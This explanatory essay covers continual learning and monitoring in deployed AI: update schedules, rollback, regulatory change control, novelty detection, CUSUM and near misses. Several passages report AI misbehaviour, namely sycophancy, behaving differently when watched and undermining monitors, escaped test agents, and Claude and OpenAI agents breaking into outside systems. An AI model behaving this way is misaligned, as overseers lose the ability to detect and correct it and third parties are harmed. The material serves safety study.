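Engineers can freeze a model until they replace it, or retrain it periodically and have people approve each new version. They can also let software train, test and release new versions automatically, or let every new example change the model as soon as it arrives.

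| Arrangement | When bad data can change the model | What can stop it beforehand | How long it can act if nothing does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Never, while that model is in use | Nothing needed | New data have no effect, but faults from the original training last until engineers replace the model |
| Periodic retraining with approval | At the next release, often weeks or months later | Filters, tests and human reviewers | Until someone notices and restores an older version, which took OpenAI about four days with GPT-4o |
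| Automatic updates behind tests | At the next release that passes, often within hours | Filters and automatic tests | Until monitoring reveals the fault, possibly through several versions |
| Immediate online learning | At once | Automatic filters on incoming data | Until someone stops the learning and restores an earlier state; Microsoft took most of a day to withdraw Tay |

The first row covers only the model's parameters. An agent built on a frozen model can still store a harmful note and act on it minutes later.

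Suppose a rating site learns at once, moving its estimate m of a product one hundredth of the way towards each new rating r:

m ← m + 0.01(r − m)

Honest ratings have kept a site's estimate, m, at 2. An attacker then sends 69 ratings of 5 in a row, which raises m to 3.5 within minutes. Another site collects ratings all day and averages them each night. If it receives 10,000 honest ratings that day, the same 69 fives raise its average from 2 to only 2.02, and staff have until the evening to notice that the fives arrived together.

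The site that learns immediately also recovers faster. The next 69 honest ratings of 2 bring its estimate down to 2.75, while the other site displays its small error for a full day. Immediate learning therefore makes the damage larger but shorter-lived, unless the attacker continues the attack.

### One update from collection to rollback

Suppose an email provider's spam filter handles two million messages a day, and the provider updates it weekly. During the week, the provider collects messages that users have marked as spam or moved out of the spam folder. It records when each example arrived, which account supplied it and which version of the filter was running. The running filter does not learn from these examples yet.

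The provider then removes duplicates, limits how many examples one account can supply, and drops accounts whose labels are usually wrong. Staff also check a random 300 of the week's 100,000 examples. If 1% of the examples are malicious, staff have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If only 20 are malicious, the chance is about 6%, so this check can catch a crude attack but will probably miss a small, targeted one.

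Engineers next train a copy of the filter on the new examples mixed with older ones. They include the older ones because a neural network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so learning something new can overwrite old skills. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that researchers first saw this "catastrophic forgetting" in tiny networks over 35 years ago and that it still affects large language models.

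Regression tests check whether the new version can still do what the old one did. Suppose the current filter misclassifies 200 of 10,000 stored messages and the new one misclassifies 150. The new filter may have corrected 130 old mistakes and made 80 new ones. If 30 of the new mistakes are password-reset emails, the provider should probably reject the new filter. The provider should also compare each candidate with a much older version, because small changes can add up. If each update changes the classification of 1% of messages, 50 updates could change the classification of up to half.

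A version that passes the tests goes to a small share of users, such as a random 1%. Suppose it has a fault the tests missed and wrongly blocks one message in 1,000, which comes to 20 messages a day at 1% of users, or 2,000 a day if everyone has it. Suppose also that every blocked message causes a complaint and the provider investigates after 40 complaints. The investigation starts after two days in the small release and after 29 minutes in a full one, with 40 messages blocked in either case. If staff need another six hours to confirm the fault and withdraw the version, it blocks five more messages in the small release and 500 more in the full one. The small release helps mainly by limiting the damage while staff work out what to do. It also leaves the other 99% of users as a comparison group, which can reveal faults that nobody complains about.

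Some faults appear only at scale. One Waymo car asking for help at a dark junction causes no backlog, but many asking at once could. If a ride-hailing service tried new matching rules on a few riders, they would compete with everyone else for the same drivers, so the trial would affect the comparison group too. Lyft reduces this problem by alternating between old and new policies, so that at any moment one policy applies to everyone in the trial.

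To roll back, the provider returns users to a version from before the bad data arrived. This may not be the most recent old version, so the provider needs to keep several and know what data each learned from. It also has to examine the data collected while the faulty version was running. Users seldom move messages out of the spam folder if they never saw them, so the filter's mistakes may look like correct decisions in the next week's training data. A rollback also can't undo harm that has already happened, such as a job offer expiring in someone's spam folder.

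### How regulators handle planned changes

A maker that needs fresh approval for every retraining will rarely retrain its product, but one that can change an approved product freely may turn it into something the regulator never assessed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses both problems with predetermined change control plans, which let makers of medical devices carry out changes that the agency has reviewed in advance.

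The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, their likely effects, and how the maker will develop, validate and introduce them. The agency reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker then needs no new submission for each change the plan describes. The 2024 edition divides the method for making changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures, much like the stages of the email filter's update. The guidance is not binding, and makers can propose another approach that satisfies the law.

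One example is Caption Guidance, software that helps nurses and other non-specialists take usable ultrasound pictures of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, in its 2021 action plan for medical AI, singled out the maker's use of a change control plan for future modifications. A plan for such software might allow retraining on pictures from more types of ultrasound machine, as long as each new version guides users at least as well as the last. Extending the software to another organ would presumably need a new application.

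These plans suit periodic retraining and perhaps automatic updates that must pass tests before release. They are poorly suited to immediate learning, because the maker can't evaluate each new state of the model before patients encounter it. They also cover only changes that the maker can describe beforehand, so if something unexpected happens in an open environment, the maker may have to apply again.

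The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems. Three of its provisions, as adopted, deal with change:

- Article 15(4) covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must deal with any such feedback loops.
- Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before sale, after a substantial modification. For systems that continue to learn, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and documented it at the first assessment.
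- Article 72 requires providers to monitor how their systems perform throughout their lifetime.

Article 43(4) resembles the FDA's plans, but the FDA reviews every plan itself, whereas the AI Act lets providers of many high-risk systems carry out their own conformity assessment. Those providers may release a system without anyone outside the company having reviewed the planned changes.

Most of this does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable after delays in preparing technical standards and national arrangements made compliance harder than expected. Under the amended *Article 113*, the Act's definition of high-risk systems and its main requirements for them, including Article 15, apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August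 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

*Article 113* does not postpone the sections containing Articles 43 and 72, but these articles concern only high-risk systems, so they can have little effect before the definition of such systems applies. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, lists the high-risk obligations as a whole under the two new dates.

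The Omnibus moved machinery, including many factory robots, to a separate set of rules. According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the text, the European Commission must carry over the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its monitoring duties, and the new rules should apply by 2 August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over does not include Article 43.

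The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has been more restrictive. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers only models trained offline and frozen at the time of approval, and excludes those that learn in operation. The paper is guidance, not a legal ban, but it gives a company no route to approval for an aircraft system that learns in flight. The company could still collect data in flight, retrain the model on the ground and seek approval for the new version.

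### Whether an approval can last

Approving changes in advance works only if someone can predict them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a kind of system for which prediction keeps failing. An observer watches its outputs arrive one by one and tries to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error about output T after seeing only the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

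Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T)

If the observer stops learning, then for any future output, some later one will be harder to predict, but seeing more outputs always makes a given future output easier to predict. Both conditions hold, for example, if the error in predicting output T after seeing t outputs is T − t. After ten outputs, the error is 1 for the eleventh and 10 for the twentieth. After 19 outputs, the error for the twentieth has fallen to 1.

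The conditions exclude mere randomness. A television showing static is learnable, but it offers nothing new once the observer knows the statistics of the static. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the television stays novel, but earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Whether a system meets the definition depends on who observes it and for how long. A player who knew perfect Go would find nothing new in a Go program's successive strategies, although human experts do. Hughes and colleagues also require the observer to choose the measure of error before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise, the observer could ignore the system's outputs and find novelty in something they had invented themselves.

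By this standard, existing systems fall short in different ways. AlphaGo kept producing strategies that surprised experts, but only within Go. AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated world with 25 billion possible tasks, produced little that was new after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues say that language models trained on a fixed dataset are not open-ended for anyone who can model that data, though they may seem so to people, who can't remember it all. Retraining on new data, or letting a model build on its own earlier text, could change this.

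Sheth and colleagues apply this definition to approvals, which they say fail when an early output stays within the accepted risk ε but a later one exceeds it. They define this failure but don't prove that it will happen. Novelty makes outputs harder to predict, but it doesn't make them more harmful. A program that prints ever stranger melodies could be open-ended and harmless forever. Similarly, Sheth and colleagues concede that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a loss of alignment over time.

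The account's assessment of both outputs is also based on what the overseer knows at one time, so it describes a later risk that she could already estimate. It would be more worrying if she still estimated a low risk and was wrong. Novelty need not grow by any minimum amount either. For example, if the prediction error for outputs one, two and three steps ahead is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and so on towards 1, both conditions hold although the error never exceeds 1.

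The argument is still a good reason not to treat one approval as permanent when new outputs could do serious harm. If hard limits keep the harm from any possible output below ε, an approval can last as long as the limits do. Without such limits, the overseer has to review outputs or versions as they appear. Sheth and colleagues suggest a cap on how much each output may differ from the last, monitors that need little compute and pass suspicious cases to more capable ones, and safety tests that change with the system. They acknowledge that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, but argue that agents with memories already show some of the same problems.

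### The case for continual learning

A system can keep learning without being open-ended. Hughes and colleagues note that it might cycle through the same few strategies forever as conditions change. Behdin and colleagues defend this more modest kind of continual learning. They have in mind systems that lack the capacity or training budget for the best possible behaviour, so no fixed behaviour is best in every situation they will meet.

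Even an industrial robot arm that repeats one task loses accuracy as its joints wear. Behdin and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. The growing friction caused a controller that stopped learning after training to fail, while one that kept learning maintained its performance. The example favors continued learning because the change is gradual and the measure of success is reliable, with nobody trying to corrupt it.

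Proponents of letting a learning system decide when to update accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to learn. They object mainly to people choosing the time, because people can act only on what they have noticed. But people who decide when to update can also reject a bad update, so leaving the decision to the system removes a safeguard.

They recommend continuous monitoring, artificial changes during development to test how well a system adapts, and fallback policies in case it misbehaves. They also advise developers to treat saved models as evolving rather than fixed. That advice conflicts with the need for a fallback, because a developer can return only to a state it has kept and tested.

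Evidence from industry supports frequent learning more clearly than immediate learning. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied models that predict when machines at the engineering company Bosch need maintenance. Over five years the data grew to cover 25 product configurations, and a model had to learn each new one without forgetting those still in production. The machines generated too much data for Bosch to keep it all and retrain from scratch. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning, separate models for each configuration and online learning. A new configuration arrived about every ten weeks on average, which would leave plenty of time to test each update.

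How often to update depends on how fast the world changes and how much each update costs. Suppose errors from outdated information cost $200 a day more for every day since the last update, and each update costs $40,000, including checks and the expected harm from faults. With U days between updates, the average daily cost is

100U + 40,000/U

This is lowest, at $4,000, when U is 20 days. If better automatic tests and a quick rollback reduce the cost of an update to $400, the best interval falls to two days. Behdin and colleagues' argument is therefore strongest where conditions change quickly and mistakes are cheap to reverse, as with code suggestions. It is weak where one bad update could kill people, because the result then depends mainly on the expected harm from a fault, which is largely guesswork.

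### How far leading models learn after release

Transformer reported around the start of 2026 that developers freeze the parameters of their leading models at release. Telling a model in a chat that it did well does not change its parameters. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is consulting information that software has stored in a separate database. Transformer considers freezing good given current methods, because bad actors could otherwise corrupt a model through feedback, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget some of its training.

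These models do learn from use between versions, as GPT-4o did from users' ratings. Cursor's models come closer to continuous learning, with new versions every few hours, but each version is frozen while people use it.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that AI companies are wasting their most valuable data by not training models on what happens when people use them. Companies can train a coding model by having it attempt the same task thousands of times in identical simulators. They can't do this for winning a court case or building a business, because no attempt can be repeated under the same conditions and the result may take years. He thinks models will have to learn such skills from real experience. If he is right, the skills that models most need to learn during use are those needed in open environments, where the data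 are also hardest to check.

Patel also describes the opposing view, that a model might not need to change its parameters if it could read a long enough record of its previous work. Google's Titans design is an intermediate approach. According to Transformer, it adds a small memory module that updates its own parameters whenever something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Tests of the frozen part alone would not show how the whole system behaves after a month of use.

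The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a more direct experiment from November 2026, which nobody had yet independently replicated. Researchers at six American universities gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own parameters and a set of graded maths answers. The model had no internet access and could test an edit up to 20 times before submitting or withdrawing it. Eight reported sessions under the main procedure produced three edits, the best of which raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began from the original model, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller models either made no edit or damaged themselves.

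The newspaper also reports an earlier experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra raised a small model's score on a maths test from 7.9% to 48.1% by changing only 0.016% of its parameters. Limiting how many parameters an update may change would therefore do little to limit how much behaviour changes. The researchers who ran the November experiment want a person to approve every model that edits itself, which would make its learning a form of retraining with approval.

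## Detecting inputs and changes the designers did not foresee

A company can narrow a system's operating domain or roll back a bad update only after it has noticed a problem. In an open environment, the problem may be something nobody has described, so staff can't simply search for it. The Good–Turing method can be used to estimate how often new kinds of input will arrive, but not to identify them. For that, designers use a novelty detector, a component that flags inputs unlike those in the training data.

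### Making room for the unknown

A classifier trained only on dogs, frogs and birds gives every picture one of those three labels, even a picture of a raccoon. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) traces this to the way many classifiers draw a boundary between the known classes and give every input on one side the same label, however far it lies from any training example.

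Scheirer and colleagues defined open space risk as the share of the space labelled as a class that lies far from any training example of that class:

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

Here f(x) is 1 if the classifier assigns input x to the class and 0 if it doesn't. S is a large region that includes all the training examples of the class, and O is the part of S that lies far from them. A classifier could keep this risk very low by accepting only near-copies of its training examples, but it would then reject many genuine members of the class. The method therefore minimises open space risk together with R_E, the ordinary error on the training data:

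R_O(f) + λR_E(f)

The constant λ sets how much training errors count.

Suppose a machine sorts apples from lemons by a single measurement of shape, from 0 to 100. The training apples measure 20 to 30. The training lemons measure 50 to 60, except for 2% that are unusually long and measure 80. If "far" means more than 5 from the nearest training lemon, three possible rules for recognising a lemon compare as follows.

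| Measurements labelled "lemon" | Open space risk | Training lemons missed |
|---|---|---|
| Above 40 | 50% | None |
| 45 to 85 | 25% | None |
| 45 to 65 | 0% | 2% |

An ordinary classifier would use the first rule, which labels a banana measuring 95 as a lemon. The other two reject the banana. The narrowest rule has the lowest total when λ is below 12.5, so the choice depends on how much the designers mind rejecting unusual lemons. None of the rules rejects a lime that measures 55.

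Scheirer and colleagues call their formula only one possible definition of the risk. They also proposed a measure of how open a recognition problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The openness formula gives 71% for Dietterich's insect classifier, which was trained on 54 kinds and had to recognise the same 54, if it could encounter all 1,200 American species, and 96% if it could encounter all 76,000 in the world. The formula can be used for insects but not for a city street, because it requires a count of everything the system might encounter.

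Bendale (2016) later extended the idea to neural networks with OpenMax, an added layer that estimates the probability that an input belongs to an unknown class, and proved that open space risk stays bounded. OpenMax can recognize the banana as unknown, but not the lime, because the lime resembles a lemon on the only measurement the machine takes.

### What the detectors measure

A neural network that classifies images first turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and then uses them to compute a score for each class. Most novelty detectors use either the features, to measure how far they lie from those of the training images, or the scores, to measure how unsure the network is about the label.

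*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that neither quantity shows whether an image is new. A network trained on cats and dogs learns only what separates cats from dogs. If an airplane has some of those features, the network may confidently call it a cat. The network may also be unsure how to label a photograph that contains nothing new, because it shows two objects at once.

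In one test, the researchers trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A common distance measure gave a dog a higher novelty score than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The training task had not required the network to learn the features that distinguish dogs from cats. The researchers also tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors based on uncertainty also accepted over 60% of novel ones on average.

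Several obvious remedies helped less than one might hope:

- Adding an "anything else" class works if the examples in it resemble what turns up later. A network that knew keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", recognised bottles and cans as unknown but often failed on hamsters and mice.
- Training the network to be unsure about a set of unfamiliar images improved detection on most tests with new classes. It also cut accuracy by over 10% on familiar objects in altered conditions, which a system in an open environment needs to handle.
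- Measuring the network's uncertainty about its own parameters becomes less useful with more training data. The parameters become more certain, although unknown objects are no rarer.
- Larger networks trained on more data learn more features and detect more. But even the largest had over 5% error on hard cases when a simple classifier had seen both familiar and novel examples.

Li and colleagues call this last error irreducible, which is a little strong, because their comparison classifier was linear and a more flexible one might have separated more of the images. The result does show that a detector can fail even when it is given examples of the unforeseen inputs, which designers would not have in practice.

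Modelling the familiar data directly doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose familiar sensor readings average 0 and novel ones average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector with a perfect model of the familiar readings flags readings far from 0 in either direction, and it ranks a novel reading as more suspicious than a familiar one about 86% of the time. A detector that flags only high readings does so 92% of the time, but nobody could choose it without knowing that the novel readings would be high.

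Dietterich reached a similar conclusion by studying which features drive the scores. Novel objects score low because they activate fewer of a network's learned features. The network therefore detects missing familiar features rather than new ones. It would recognise an elephant with wings as an elephant and ignore the wings, but it might classify an ordinary elephant half hidden by a tree as novel. In the experiments he reviews, one of the better measures had a 73% to 91% chance of ranking a novel image above a familiar one.

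Dietterich is more optimistic than Li and colleagues about progress. In his slides *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (2025), he writes that large models trained on varied data have brought major improvements. He also writes that "No method can guarantee to detect all novelty". The two positions are compatible, since a detector can be worth having even if nobody can rely on it alone.

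Flagging everything new would not be ideal. If a hospital buys a different scanner, a diagnostic system should preferably read the new images correctly. Li and colleagues point out that designers work hard to make networks ignore such differences, so it is odd to expect the same networks to flag them.

### When detection can't be learned

Some of these failures come from particular networks, but there are also mathematical limits. In 2022 Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, examined whether any algorithm could learn to detect novel inputs from familiar examples alone. They extended the analysis in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). Roughly, detection is learnable over a set of situations if some algorithm satisfies

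E[R(A(S)) − R*] ≤ ε(n), with ε(n) → 0 as n grows

in every one of them. S is a set of n familiar training examples and A(S) is the classifier the algorithm produces from them. R is its error on the mix of familiar and novel inputs in use, and R* is the lowest error that any classifier of the permitted type could achieve there.

No algorithm can perform well in every situation if familiar and novel inputs overlap in some of them. Suppose everything that measures 25 to 30 at one packing plant is an apple, while at another plant most fruit in that range is a new variety of pear. The best rule accepts fruit in that range at the first plant and rejects it at the second. The training apples are the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same classifier and does badly at one of the plants, however many apples it trains on.

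Detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and novel inputs don't overlap. For detectors built from a standard kind of neural network, Fang and colleagues showed that detection is learnable in all such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Images from a digital camera meet this condition, but "learnable" here means only that the detector succeeds as the training data grow without limit. They found detection more promising where novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

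Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic because detection works reasonably well in practice. They show that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker standard that lets the amount of data needed vary from case to case. This makes detection possible in more settings, but designers may not know whether they have collected enough data for theirs.

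### Ten thousand alarms a day

Even a good detector can produce more alarms than anyone can read. Suppose a system receives a million inputs a day, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector catches 95% of the dangerous inputs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Each day it misses five dangerous inputs and raises 95 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real.

In general, if a share π of inputs is dangerous, and the detector flags a share s of those and a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

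πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The result depends heavily on π. If an attack raises the number of dangerous inputs to 10,000 a day, about 49% of the same detector's alarms are real. On a quiet day nearly all of its alarms are false, so staff learn to assume that any alarm is false.

At two minutes per alarm, reading 10,100 alarms takes about 336 hours, or six hours each for 56 people. If each reading costs $2, the company pays about $212 for every dangerous input it finds. That's cheap if the input could have led to a death, but not if it could have led to an undeserved $50 refund.

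Reducing false alarms affects the workload more than catching a few more dangerous inputs does. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless inputs instead of 1%, staff would have about 1,100 alarms to read. Alternatively, a slower and more expensive check could examine only the flagged inputs. If it kept 90% of the dangerous ones and 2% of the harmless ones, staff would have about 286 alarms to read, of which roughly 86 would be real. The two stages together would miss about 14 dangerous inputs instead of five.

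This calculation assumes that the second check doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Two models trained on similar data may flag the same harmless inputs and miss the same dangerous ones. Anthropic's first automated search for transcripts of escaped test agents missed one of the four serious incidents the company later found.

The detectors that Li and colleagues tested were much worse than the one in this example. Set to accept 95% of familiar inputs, they would raise 50,000 false alarms a day on a million familiar inputs and still miss more than half of the novel ones. The tests included deliberately difficult images, so a detector might do better on ordinary inputs.

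Detecting novel inputs is also different from detecting dangerous ones. A delivery van in new colours is novel but harmless. A ring attack on a Go program uses only legal moves, and an email that redirects a payment to an attacker's account may look like any other invoice. Designers who know of a particular danger should therefore build a check for it instead of relying on novelty detection to catch it.

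### Detecting gradual change

A detector that examines one input at a time can miss a slow change, because no single input looks unusual. Staff can detect such a change by adding up small deviations over many days. A standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954.

Let xₜ be the number of errors that staff find on day t, μ the normal daily average, and k an allowance for ordinary variation. The running total starts at zero and changes each day:

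Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Staff investigate when S reaches a threshold h. Good days lower S, but never below zero, so a long good record can't hide a recent decline.

Suppose staff check a random 1,000 answers from a chatbot each day and normally find 20 errors. They want to notice a rise to 25, so they set k to 2.5, half the difference. Over five successive days they find 24, 18, 27, 26 and 29 errors. None of these counts would be alarming by itself, but the total goes to 1.5, 0, 4.5, 8 and 14.5.

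A low threshold detects the rise sooner but causes more false alarms. The approximate averages for this example are:

| Threshold h | Time between false alarms | Delay in detecting a rise to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About two months | 4 to 5 days |
| 20 | Nearly two years | 8 to 9 days |
| 30 | Nearly two decades | 12 to 13 days |

Each increase of 10 in the threshold delays detection by about four more days and makes false alarms more than ten times rarer. If staff instead investigated any single day with 35 or more errors, false alarms would be about as rare as with a threshold of 20, but the rise would take about a month to detect.

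These figures are for one measurement. A company that monitors 500 of them, each with a false alarm every two years, has to investigate about 250 false alarms a year. It can raise all the thresholds, which makes detection slower, or monitor fewer things, in which case it may miss the one that changes.

Staff also have to choose what size of change the method should detect. A rise from 20 errors to 22 stays within the allowance, so the total tends to fall back towards zero and reaches the threshold only after a run of bad days. With a threshold of 20, that takes between six and seven weeks on average, compared with 8 to 9 days for a rise to 25. If staff keep updating the normal average from recent days, the average will absorb a slow decline in performance. They should keep a fixed reference from a period when they knew the system worked.

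### When the correct answers arrive late or never

CUSUM can only count errors that somebody recognises. A bank may not learn for a year that a borrower will default, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. If correct answers arrive 90 days late, the rise in the example takes about 98 days to detect. At a million uses a day, by then the chatbot would have given roughly 490,000 more wrong answers than usual.

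In the meantime, designers can monitor the inputs and the system's answers, which are available immediately. They might track the share of inputs that a novelty detector flags or how often the system gives each answer. This can reveal covariate shift, such as the first time a camera system sees snow. It can't reveal pure concept drift, in which the inputs look the same as before but the correct answers have changed. If a tax authority changes a rule overnight, people may ask a chatbot the same questions as before, and its answers will look normal too.

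Paying people to check a random sample of answers avoids the delay if they can work out the correct answers themselves. But detecting the rise takes longer with a smaller sample, about six weeks if they check 100 answers a day instead of 1,000 and the rate of false alarms stays the same.

Complaints cost less to collect, but users can't complain about errors they don't notice, and those who do respond aren't typical. Participants in workshops for the US standards institute NIST's report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) said that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Ratings can also be misleadingly positive, as when users in OpenAI's trial seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o.

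### Near misses

Accidents are the clearest evidence that a system is unsafe, but near misses (events that could easily have caused harm but didn't) and anomalies can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. Dietterich therefore recommends that organisations count both as key indicators.

Near misses also provide evidence faster than accidents do. Suppose a fleet has an accident every 1,000 days on average and a near miss every ten. In 90 days it can expect nine near misses and 0.09 accidents. If a fault doubles both rates, the expected number of near misses rises to 18, which staff would probably notice, while the most likely number of accidents is still zero. This works only if the fault affects near misses and accidents alike.

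Near misses that involve known hazards are fairly easy to detect. Designers set a safety margin around each hazard, such as two metres between a car and any pedestrian, and record every time the system enters it. Hard braking and sudden steering are other signs. For a software agent, a blocked action can also be a sign. If a limit stops a refund agent from paying $5,000, no improper payment goes out, but staff learn that something went wrong before the limit applied.

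A margin doesn't catch every near miss. Dietterich describes a pedestrian who sees a car coming and jumps out of the way. The car measures a gap of more than two metres and so records no problem, although it would have broken the rule if the pedestrian had stayed put. To detect such a case, the car has to calculate what would have happened if the pedestrian hadn't jumped.

An earlier set of slides, Dietterich, in *What High-Reliability Human Organizations can Teach Us about Robust Artificial Intelligence*, gives a general definition. Let U(s) be the value of ending up in state s. Go back k steps, change the state or the action slightly, and calculate the state s′ that would have followed. The event was a near miss if

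U(s′) ≪ U(s)

For example, a car travelling at 13 metres a second stops one metre short of a cyclist. If it had braked a tenth of a second later, it would have needed another 1.3 metres to stop and would have hit the cyclist.

Identifying a near miss requires a causal model of how people and objects would have behaved if something had been different, and in an open environment that model is incomplete. It may correctly predict how a car would have braked but not what a pedestrian would have done. Designers also have to decide how small a change must be for a drive to count as a near miss, since almost any drive would have ended badly if enough had been different. Dietterich said in 2025 that AI still needs methods for detecting near misses.

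Someone then has to find the cause. Dietterich's example is a network of more than 500 weather stations in Africa, whose software looks for broken sensors. An unusual combination of temperature and humidity may mean that one of the two sensors is faulty, but it doesn't show which. If the temperature record looks normal over time and matches nearby stations, the humidity sensor is more likely to be the faulty one. This works because the possible causes are few and known. On a street, the cause may be one that nobody has thought of. In the earlier slides, Dietterich gave the field a B for detecting anomalies and near misses but a D for explaining them.

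### Who reads the alarms and who can stop the system

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or program acts on it. A program can respond within a fraction of a second by triggering a prepared fallback, such as pulling a car over. When no prepared fallback fits the problem, people who understand the alarm and have the authority to respond must handle it.

Dietterich draws on research into organisations that do dangerous work but rarely have accidents, such as air traffic control, nuclear power plants and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Their staff assume the system has undiscovered faults and treat each anomaly or near miss as a sign of one. During a crisis, authority passes to whoever can best solve the problem, regardless of rank. The patient safety movement in medicine adopted a similar rule that lets any member of a surgical team halt an operation.

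The same slides list failures of attention and trust. Some aircraft autopilots have given pilots hundreds of unimportant alarms and buried important information in complicated displays. A Patriot missile system mistook a returning British fighter jet for an incoming missile. The crew was new to the equipment, and its radio link to other teams was broken. It could have stopped the launch but lacked the information to know that it should. It trusted the system and fired, killing two people.

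If anyone may stop the system, people will sometimes stop it needlessly. This does little harm with a coding assistant that can return to its previous version within minutes, but suddenly halting a fleet of robotaxis can block a city's streets. The company should therefore prepare a safe way to stop the system and let junior staff use it without asking permission. They will hesitate less if a mistaken stop does little damage and nobody punishes them for it.

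Researchers disagree about how far good organisation can prevent accidents. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in extremely complex systems and will lead to catastrophe if the system can cause one. Dietterich concludes that nobody should deploy AI without ensuring that the human organisation around it is highly reliable. That requirement is too strict for a program that suggests films, but reasonable where a failure could kill people. Perrow's argument implies that even a reliable organisation may not be enough in such cases.

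Reliability can also decline. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson warns that systems tend to drift towards the limit of what is safe after budget and staff cuts. She counts regulators and elected officials, as well as the company, among those who keep a system safe.

The alarm example shows how this can happen without anyone noticing. Suppose the company cuts its readers from 56 to 28, and those 28 read a random half of the alarms. They now find about 47 dangerous inputs a day instead of 95. Reports to management show fewer dangerous inputs and lower costs, which looks like an improvement. The harm from the 48 missed each day may appear much later or never be traced to the cut.

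The company can measure the loss by planting known test cases among the alarms. If readers found 95% of the planted cases before the cut and 50% afterwards, managers can see how much detection has fallen. The test cases have to resemble real ones, and readers must not be able to tell which are planted.

### How companies monitor AI systems now

For NIST's report on current monitoring practice, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in April and May 2025 with experts from government, industry and universities, and reviewed 87 papers published up to June 2025. They divide monitoring into six categories: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it resists attack and misuse, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society.

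The study found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary but few established methods for doing it. Participants said they lacked trusted standards, often didn't know what to measure, and had trouble defining normal performance, which methods like CUSUM require as a baseline for detecting deviations. Many also lacked reliable correct answers to check outputs against.

Organisations often lack the information they need to detect unforeseen inputs and changes. A company that builds a product on another firm's model can see how customers use the product but not how the model works, while the model's developer may know little about how it is used. An organisation may not know which AI services its staff use on their personal accounts. Logs could fill some of these gaps, but they can contain private data that a company is not legally allowed to share. A developer that publishes a model's parameters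 for anyone to download may be unable to monitor the copies at all.

Monitoring also takes money and skilled people, and competition pushes companies to release products quickly. Some participants said that customers had little reason to pay for monitoring as an extra feature. Leveson would expect safety to erode under these conditions, which affect even companies that have never cut a budget.

A more capable system may also change its behaviour when it detects that someone is watching. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes this as a challenge for monitoring. Workshop participants asked how to detect a model that tries to undermine its monitors. A running count of errors would look normal because the model would behave well wherever staff were counting.

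The report records what practitioners and researchers found difficult, but it doesn't measure how many companies monitor their systems or how well. Its evidence also predates the large incidents of 2026. In those incidents, Anthropic searched its transcripts only after Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems, and OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its own agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

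Participants in NIST's workshops asked who is responsible for fixing a problem. They also asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" A company can settle this before release by naming someone on every shift who is authorized to stop the system, and by staging a fault to check that the alarm reaches that person in time.
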